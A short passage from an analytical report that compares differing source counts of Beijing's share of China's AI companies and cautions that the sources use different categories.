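Beijing's reported share of China's AI companies rises across the sources, but they count different categories ("core" firms, "AI-related" companies and "AI enterprises"), so this apparent rise is no more reliable than the apparent fall in models. By the Bureau's count, Beijing had 29 percent of core firms in October 2022, and Ben Jiang reported a share of more than a third by mid-2023. The Commission's follow-up report gives about 40 percent of AI-related companies. For 2024, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) reports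 more than 2,400 AI enterprises, half of the national total.
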